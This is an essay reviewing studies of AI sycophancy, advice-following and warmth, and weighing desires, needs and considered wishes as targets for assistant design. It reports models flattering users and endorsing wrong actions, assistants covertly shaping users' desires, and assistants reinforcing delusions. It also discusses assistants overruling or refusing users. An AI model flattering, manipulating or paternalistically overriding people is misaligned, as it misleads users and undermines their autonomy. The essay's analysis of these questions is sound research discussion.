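Researchers use "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

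Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-round live chat with an assistant set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. Participants who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

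If these participants had been rating replies to train an assistant, their preferences would have taught it to flatter. But the experiment had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery making people stubborn rather than criticism making them contrite. Some participants may also have been in the right. The "dependence" in the title means that people said they would come back, as they would to any good service.

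It is also unclear who is harmed. If the man who shouted at his sister doesn't ring her, she is the most obvious person to be harmed. He may be harmed too, if the quarrel ends a relationship he needs, but the experiment stopped long before anyone could find out.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), improves on this with a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a main trial that lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

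Participants with the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and felt more understood. At the end, they felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, against 0.56 for the neutral assistant). But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). They didn't spend less time with others, and their moods were no worse than other participants'.

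The effect is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs replicating. It still bears on the need for relatedness. An assistant that makes someone feel understood provides part of the experience of closeness without other people. So a developer who measured relatedness with a question like "Do you feel understood?" might record an improvement while the person's friendships became less satisfying.

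In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

This result may differ from the survey in which half of people asked for truthfulness because the two groups were different people, and some may want truth about history and comfort about their marriage. But Cheng and colleagues report a more worrying explanation, which is that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who wants an honest opinion and mistakes flattery for one is like the novelist who wrongly believes that she has written a great book. Her desire is unfulfilled,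 but she rates the response as if it were fulfilled. Flattery of this kind fails even by the standard of giving people what they want.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, found similar evidence in real use. The researchers used automated tools to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that others are persecuting him or by writing personal messages that he sends word for word. Severe cases came up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with more potential for distortion more favourably than others. But where users appeared to have acted on the advice or adopted its value judgements, ratings fell below average, and some users expressed regret. Approval seems to have been a poor guide to what benefited users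 mainly before they experienced the consequences, although those who had come to believe something false kept giving good ratings.

### Advice that people follow

Acting on advice is a stronger sign of approval than clicking a button. *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), reports what happened to people who did. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then a popular model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group chatted with the same model about hobbies.

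Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The share was hardly lower when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and life satisfaction, into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no difference.

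People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the control group, where the advice might have been about a topic such as watercolours. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

The trial shows that a developer can't treat compliance as evidence of benefit. Three quarters of people did as the model suggested, but on average they ended up no better off than people who had talked to it about their hobbies. The trial can't show whether advice from an AI model is better than no conversation at all, because everyone in it talked to one. Nor does it show that the advice is useless. The conversations lasted only twenty minutes, and few people would expect a single chat, even with a sensible friend, to affect a general measure of wellbeing three weeks later.

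### Warmth that wears off

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to testing wanting and liking separately. The researchers altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and chatty and tried to befriend the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

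Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the model was, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more engaging. They never found the friendlier versions more helpful than the colder ones.

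The measures of wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Friendlier models produced more sadness (by 6 points), and it grew over the month. Those models also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in the future. Four weeks of use did not detectably benefit participants' emotional or social health.

The trial measured pleasure and wanting separately, but less cleanly than the experiments on rats. "Engaging" doesn't describe only pleasure, since an engaging conversation is partly one that people want to continue. Sadness at parting isn't a clear measure of wanting either, because people are sad to lose things they enjoy. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The intention to seek more companionship is better evidence of wanting,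 although stating an intention is still different from wanting triggered by a cue.

The finding about first impressions matters more for preference training. A rater comparing two replies is like a participant on the first day, when the friendly model had its largest advantage. An assistant trained on such choices will be friendlier than people would choose after a month with it. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and found that scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on first impressions would produce this kind of trend, but so would a deliberate decision to make assistants friendlier.

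Familiarity can raise ratings too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another group's had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had neither. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot over the five days and to find it more useful and competent. Personalisation made no difference to any of these ratings, even though people noticed it.

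Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes and behaviour rather than health or happiness, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot benefited people. It suggests that ratings can rise without the product improving, since the third group's chatbot had no more information on Friday than on Monday. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking other people had fallen in two of the groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had a profile from the questionnaire. Every participant used a chatbot, though, so some of these changes might have come from answering the same questions every day.

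### Where people gained

Some results favour giving people what they ask for. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, participants who talked to a version of GPT-4o that knew their circumstances followed its advice slightly more often than those whose version knew nothing about them (78% against 74%). They also had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up, so approval and benefit moved together. The gain in wellbeing was very small and only brought them level with participants who had talked about hobbies. But assignment was random, so the gain is unlikely to reflect the kind of person who takes advice.

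Assistants may also give better advice than people would otherwise find. In *When AI Gives Advice*, two studies with 210 participants had experts compare replies from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. This doesn't show that anyone who took the advice was better off, but rating its effectiveness is a judgement about benefit, and flattery was less likely to sway the experts because the advice wasn't about their own conflicts. Reddit is a relevant comparison because a lonely person at midnight who doesn't use an assistant is more likely to turn to a forum than to a therapist.

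The trials of flattery and friendliness also found less harm than the headlines might suggest. Sycophantic conversations left people feeling better at the time and did not worsen their moods over three weeks. In the trial of advice, between 6 and 8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but this was equally common whatever they had talked about. The trials were not designed to study people in crisis, so these averages are weak evidence about them. Most of the trials used models from 2024, and newer ones may flatter more or less.

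All of this research concerns personal advice and conversation, where what people approve of is most likely to differ from what benefits them. Much of what people ask an assistant to do is more like fixing a bug in a program. They want the fix, can see whether it worked, and are better off if it did, so researchers have little reason to run a three-week trial on such requests.

### Why developers don't train on outcomes

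If approval is a poor guide to benefit in personal matters, developers could train on benefit instead. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a version of their assistants trained this way, but they explain why it is difficult. The outcomes that matter, such as less regret or better relationships, appear weeks later if at all, and many other things affect them. Signals of approval are immediate and far more plentiful, so training follows them instead.

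A rater can compare two replies in a minute, but finding out which style of advice benefits people more takes much longer. Suppose one style leaves people better off by a twentieth of a standard deviation, roughly the gain from personalised advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, a developer would have to follow about 6,300 people given that style and another 6,300 given the alternative. This would take several weeks and answer only one question.

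## Desires, needs or considered wishes as an assistant's target

A developer who followed thousands of users for several weeks would still have to decide what to ask them at the end. She could ask whether they got what they wanted, whether they are doing well, or whether, looking back, they are glad of what the assistant did. A user can easily answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

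### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could be designed to follow. The table gives his definition of each and the main difficulty he finds with it.

| Target | The system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | what the user tells it to do | It may take the user too literally |
| **Expressed intentions** | what the user means it to do | The user may intend something foolish or wrong |
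| **Revealed preferences** | what the user's behaviour suggests she prefers | People choose things that harm them or others, or have learned to expect little |
| **Informed preferences** | what the user would want if rational and informed | Somebody has to correct the preferences she shows |
| **Interests** | what is best for the user, objectively speaking | It doesn't settle conflicts between people |
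| **Values** | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel illustrates the trouble with instructions by describing an AI system that researchers trained to score as many points as possible in the racing game CoastRunners. The system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

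Revealed preferences pose a technical problem as well as a moral one, because any piece of behaviour is consistent with many goals. A user who asks for ten drafts of the same email may be perfectionist, anxious or enjoying himself. Behaviour also shows little about what people want in situations they seldom face, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that what people choose is not a sufficient guide.

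Gabriel favours values, partly because a moral principle can combine several of the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people do as they like unless they harm somebody else. But a principle like Mill's mainly limits what an assistant may do to other people. A developer can't use it to decide whether an assistant should serve what a user wants for her own life or what would be good for her.

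The remaining possible targets for an assistant are a need list, considered desires and a desire profile, meaning one person's scores on a catalogue like Reiss's. A need list is a version of what Gabriel calls interests, and considered desires are close to his informed preferences. A desire profile has no exact counterpart in the table. It relies on what people report, so it avoids some of the problems with clicks, but nobody has corrected it for ignorance or haste.

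### A user's desire profile

Suppose a developer gave every user a questionnaire like Reiss's and trained the assistant to serve whichever desires scored highest. The best argument for this is that people differ and know a good deal about what matters to them. If two people asked for a plan for a week in Rome, the assistant would give a timetable to the one who loves order and a few suggestions to the one who doesn't. The developer also would not have to decide what a good life is, which is an advantage for a company whose users belong to many religions or none.

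A profile also records a user's goals, which a thumbs-up rating doesn't. An assistant that knew a user wanted status could ask whether his cover letters were getting him interviews.

Vengeance would rank near the top of some users' profiles of desires. Gabriel points out that some preferences are malicious, and that others concern how strangers should conduct their private lives. A developer could remove vengeance from the questionnaire, but she would need a reason that doesn't come from what users want.

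A subtler problem is that an assistant can satisfy someone's desires either by helping him get what he wants or by leading him to want what he is going to get anyway. The second is often easier. A man who can't find a demanding job might be just as satisfied if the assistant talked him into preferring an undemanding one.

An assistant could come to shape its users' desires without anybody planning it. If training rewards satisfied users, and users are more satisfied when they want what the assistant does well, then training will favour replies that lead them to want it. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, argue that preferences arise from a person's dealings with other people and with technology, and are not simply there from the start. An assistant that anticipates what a user will want therefore helps form that desire. If a user lets an assistant draft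 her messages and book her restaurants for a year, it may have partly shaped her taste in both.

Changing what people want isn't always bad, since teachers and friends do it all the time, but it is hard to say which changes are acceptable. Asking people afterwards doesn't help much, because somebody whose desires have changed will usually approve of the change, like the person who takes Heathwood's pill. It is better to ask whether the user would have agreed beforehand if she had known what the assistant was going to do. This test would rule out most covert steering, but also some good influences, since few people ask to have their tastes improved.

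### A need list

The main advantage of a need list is that it tracks harm. A developer who measured relatedness properly could discover that users who adored an AI companion were becoming lonelier. An assistant that serves needs also has less to gain from changing what people want. If self-determination theory is right, talking the careerist out of wanting friends would not change her need for them.

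Gabriel thinks people disagree less about wellbeing than about most other values, because nearly everybody accepts that health, security, education and relationships are part of it. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* similarly argues that people have always managed to flourish without an agreed theory of flourishing, so developers can work with imperfect measures as long as they don't confuse the measure with wellbeing itself. This advice is sensible for the items that every theory supports, but it is less helpful for the careerist, about whom the theories disagree.

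*Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Watkins and Human, 2022) calls for assistants and other AI systems that distinguish what people need from their passing wants and cravings. Such a system could measure how well it was meeting needs and help people weigh one need against another. Watkins and Human present this as a research programme and admit that scholars have not agreed on what a need is.

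In a companion paper, *Needs and Artificial Intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) use "need" much as Deci and Ryan do, and apply it to organisations as well as people. But Watkins and Human recommend a different definition as more robust, in which a need is a gap between *desired* accomplishments and current ones. On that definition, the careerist doesn't need friends unless she wants some, so an assistant that served her needs would again be serving her desires.

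Even with an agreed definition of need, a list of needs is too general to settle most requests. Human and Watkins, like Max-Neef, separate needs from satisfiers, the means of meeting them, and nearly everything people ask an assistant for is a satisfier. Someone who can't decide between two flats learns little from hearing that she needs autonomy, competence and relatedness, because she could have all three in either flat.

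The other objection is paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Watkins and Human note that whoever defines needs has power over other people, and that a system allowed to decide what a patient needs would have far more power than one that listed her options. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) describe someone who worries about a relative's health and safety and buys a system to monitor her, though the relative would rather have privacy. The buyer may be right that people need to be safe, but a list of needs doesn't show how much safety this woman would give up to be left alone.

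Self-determination theorists have the same partial answer as defenders of Parfit's list. They include autonomy among people's needs, so overruling people counts as a harm. But autonomy is only one of three needs, and a large enough gain in the other two could outweigh that harm.

### Considered desires

Considered wishes seem to combine the strengths of the other two targets. They reflect differences between people that a list of needs leaves out, and they exclude cravings and mistakes that the user would disown. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both come close to this target.

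London and Heidari write *u* for any preference that a person happens to be acting on and *v* for her well-informed, considered values. It doesn't matter if she follows *u* when choosing a pencil for signing a form. If she follows *u* in a momentous choice, and it diverges from *v*, they call this a breakdown in her agency.

In their model, *v* gives every possible way of living a separate score for each of the person's goals, such as her career and her family, without adding the scores together. One life is better for her than another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. If a new job would be better for her career and worse for her family, the model doesn't rank it above or below the old one, and the choice is hers.

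London and Heidari combine considered desires with something like a need list. They draw on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are really able to do and be. An AI system's effect on a person is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- She still has some way of living that gives her at least a minimum of every basic capability, such as health, play and ties to other people.
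- For each of the best lives that were open to her, judged by *v*, she still has an option at least as good.

A system that meets these conditions may still not benefit anyone much. London and Heidari count a benefit as meaningful only if it improves a person's basic capabilities or the best lives open to her. For many people, a speaker that plays music on command improves neither. London told Carnegie Mellon University, where he teaches, that many people had bought an Alexa and stopped using it.

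The capability approach, which London and Heidari use, is concerned with whether the careerist can have friends, while Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory is concerned with whether she does. London and Heidari discuss someone who is free to take time off but works long hours because she finds her job fulfilling, and they say that respect for her plans counts against making her stop. An assistant could therefore clear the careerist's evenings for work, provided she could have them back whenever she liked.

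Their model is meant to help developers and ethicists talk to each other, and they say they don't intend it to be turned into software. It also treats a person's values as fixed, so it can't be used to detect an assistant that changes them.

The main difficulty with considered desires is identifying them. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests watching people's behaviour for longer, or comparing new users with experienced ones to find out which choices are habits. It also suggests training on people who are already in a desirable state, such as safer drivers or happier users. But the developer would then be deciding which state is desirable, and that decision might match some users' considered desires only by luck.

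Another approach is to ask people what they would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's responses to the other 42.

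In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to get the article that the models predicted they would actually want to read most, the one they would ideally want to read most, or one picked at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table compares actual with ideal recommendations for the 2,504 people for whom the two differed. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on seven-point scales.

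| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose to read the article** | 52% | 40% |
| **Enjoyed it** | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| **Felt better off for reading it** | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| **Felt their time was well spent** | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| **Would use the service again** | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal recommendation were willing to pay about 19% more per month for the service. People clicked on and enjoyed one article more but judged the other more beneficial, and the models could distinguish the two for new people.

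The study is good evidence that a developer can predict something closer to a considered desire than a click is, but it is weaker evidence of benefit. Participants read one article and said immediately afterwards whether they were better off, and even the ideal recommendations scored just below the middle of the scale. The models tended to recommend personal finance tips as what people would ideally read and a paternity scandal as what they would actually read. Someone who thinks he ought to read about personal finance will probably also think he ought to feel better off afterwards. A quick answer about what one would ideally read is also very different from informed reflection on how to live.

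### A cutting reply to a colleague

Serving a person's desires, needs or considered wishes can lead an assistant to write different versions of the same email. Suppose a man's colleague has taken credit for his work in front of their manager, and late that evening he asks an assistant for a cutting reply. The assistant could write that or a firm but civil reply. His profile (all numbers in this example are invented) weights vengeance at 0.5, status at 0.3 and social contact at 0.2, and each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it would satisfy each desire.

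| Desire | Weight | Cutting reply | Civil reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vengeance** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Status** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Social contact** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.68** | **0.42** |

The total for the cutting reply is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.68, so an assistant that served his desires would write it.

If the assistant gives equal weight to the three needs of self-determination theory, how well the civil reply meets them depends on how he comes to send it. The assistant might impose it by refusing to write anything else, or offer it alongside the cutting one and let him choose.

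| Need | Cutting reply | Civil reply, imposed | Civil reply, offered and chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Competence** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Relatedness** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Mean** | **0.50** | **0.53** | **0.70** |

On these figures, imposing the civil reply is better for him than writing the cutting one by only 0.03, and that advantage depends on a guess about how much good a civil email would do. If the civil reply's relatedness score were 0.5 instead of 0.7, its mean would fall to 0.47, below that of the cutting reply. No assistant can judge two people's working relationship that precisely from one request.

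The case for offering a choice is much more robust. With relatedness at 0.5, the civil reply would still score 0.63 if he chose it. If he sent the cutting one instead, the only harm, compared with the assistant doing as he asked, would be the small annoyance of reading an email he didn't want.

His considered desires might favour either reply. If his anger fades by morning, the weights might be 0.1 for vengeance, 0.4 for status and 0.5 for social contact, and the cutting reply would score 0.42 and the civil one 0.53. But he may have put up with this colleague for years, and he may be proud of the cutting email for the rest of his life. The assistant has to guess, though it could suggest that he wait until morning.

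The same arithmetic shows how changing a user's desires can raise a reply's score. Suppose the assistant agrees with everything he says about his colleague until vengeance has a weight of 0.8, with status at 0.12 and social contact at 0.08. The same cutting reply now scores 0.81 instead of 0.68.

Desires, needs and considered wishes all concern what the user wants or what is good for him, so each target needs a separate limit on what the assistant will help him do to other people. A developer might reasonably let the assistant write a rude email to a colleague but not a threatening one.

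### When overruling someone is justified

London and Heidari allow that it is sometimes right to overrule a competent adult for her own good. In an example they adapt from an earlier philosopher, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them is so absorbed that she boards a train going the wrong way. The other grabs her hand and pulls her off. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

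1. He knows what she would choose, given her own considered values, if she were well informed.
2. She is unaware of a fact that would change her mind.
3. He has no chance to tell her in time.
4. What he does to her is no worse than what it prevents.

An assistant will seldom meet the third condition in a conversation, because it can tell the user what it thinks he has overlooked. It can raise any worry about the email with him, so quietly toning the email down would be unjustified even if the assistant were right about him. The assistant will often fail the first condition too, since London and Heidari expect estimates of another person's values to be wrong fairly often.

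People can also arrange in advance to be overruled. London and Heidari describe software that someone installs before a night out to stop himself from sending messages while drunk, for instance by having to solve arithmetic problems first. They think this is acceptable because he set it up himself, to prevent something specific, and it restricts him only slightly and briefly. The man with the annoying colleague could likewise tell his assistant to hold any email he writes in anger until the next day.

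### Combining the three

The example suggests a way to use both lists. The assistant would take its goal from what the user desires, ask a question or give a warning if the list of needs suggests that goal is likely to harm him, and leave the decision to him. It would write the cutting reply, mention that he has to work with this colleague on Monday, and put a civil version underneath. It would clear the careerist's evenings and ask once whether she wants to keep any of them free to see people. If someone asked it to fix a bug, it would do so without a question or warning, since the fix is unlikely to harm them.

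Used this way, the need list doesn't have to be as precise as it would if it were the target. It only has to identify which requests are likely to leave people isolated, helpless or under pressure, not which flat someone should rent. Mistakes also do less harm, because a user can ignore an unnecessary warning. The user's answer to a question is also evidence about his considered desires, and usually better evidence than a guess.

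But too many warnings would be maddening. In the email example, the man gains 0.20 if a question leads him to choose the civil reply (0.70 instead of 0.50). If the interruption takes away 0.02, another invented number, the question is worth asking when the chance that he will change his mind is more than one in ten. If an assistant asked about every brusque email, that chance would soon fall below one in ten, and people would stop reading its questions.

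Anderson and colleagues want companies to train a version of an assistant on what benefits users, offered as a mode that users would have to switch on. They would choose whether it acted as a *concierge*, which does what they ask, a *collaborator*, which thinks a problem through with them, or a *coach*, which challenges them. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's stated goals. The user could then overrule it, change the goal or switch to another role.

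Anderson and colleagues say this mode aims at wellbeing, but several of the outcomes they would measure, such as users' regret and progress towards their goals, depend on the users' own standards. In practice, the mode would aim at considered desires at least as much as at needs.

They also suggest three ways to train such an assistant. A user might keep asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. A comforting answer may be reasonable each time, but weeks of comforting answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. Raters who see one reply at a time would never notice this. The easiest remedy is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective, though researchers would have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. A more demanding remedy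 is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by whether people later regretted them.

Critics might call even this mode paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose it, can see its reasons and can leave it, but they concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. A greater weakness is that the people who would gain most may never switch it on. The popularity of Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering assistant suggests as much. Anderson and colleagues have only proposed the mode, so no one yet knows whether it would leave anyone better off.

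### Where the combined rule fails

The rule relies on warnings to change people's minds, but they often fail to when someone is addicted. Suppose a man who gambles compulsively asks an assistant to move his savings into a betting account. The assistant warns him of risks he already knows, he dismisses the warning, and it moves the money.

A block he had set up on a calmer day would protect him better. But then "the user decides" is ambiguous, because on Sunday he decided to block the transfer and tonight he decided to make it. London and Heidari would give priority to Sunday's decision, since it expresses his considered values. I think that is right for a block with an end date. It is harder to defend for one he could never remove, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If he never set up a block, the assistant can still decline to make the transfer. That is fairly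 mild paternalism, because he can make the transfer himself.

The rule also assumes that the user can decide. Someone in acute despair or experiencing a delusion may not be able to. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of people whose delusions grew over days of conversation with an assistant. Some of these users said they were distressed or asked for a sanity check, and the assistant continued as enthusiastically as before. A warning about a single request would come too late for them, because no single request has to look alarming.

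Anderson and colleagues therefore want assistants to watch for patterns such as lost sleep, growing certainty based on weak evidence, and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. An assistant that noticed one would first slow down and describe it to the person, then urge them to get help from other people if things got worse. This gives needs more weight than the combined rule does, which is right because the harm may be permanent and the person would probably be grateful later. However, people would lose some privacy, and there would be some false alarms, including about people who are merely excited about a new project.

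When an adult can no longer make decisions, the people who decide for her are supposed to choose what she would have chosen, going by the values she used to express, but a small child has no such history. London and Heidari limit their model to competent adults. Anderson and colleagues observe that a good parent doesn't hand over sweets every time a child asks. An assistant shouldn't treat adults that way, but the approach suits a six-year-old, whose needs should usually count for more than her requests. A fifteen-year-old should have much more say. An assistant often can't tell whether a user is a child, or how old, and if it treated everybody as a child to be safe, it would be paternalistic towards most of its users.

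Finally, the rule applies only when somebody asks for something. The contented woman who never learned to read is unlikely to ask an assistant for lessons, and a child who has never heard of zinc won't ask for it. An assistant could raise such things unprompted, but it would be setting the goal itself. The longer it did so, the harder it would be to tell the user's desires from its own suggestions.
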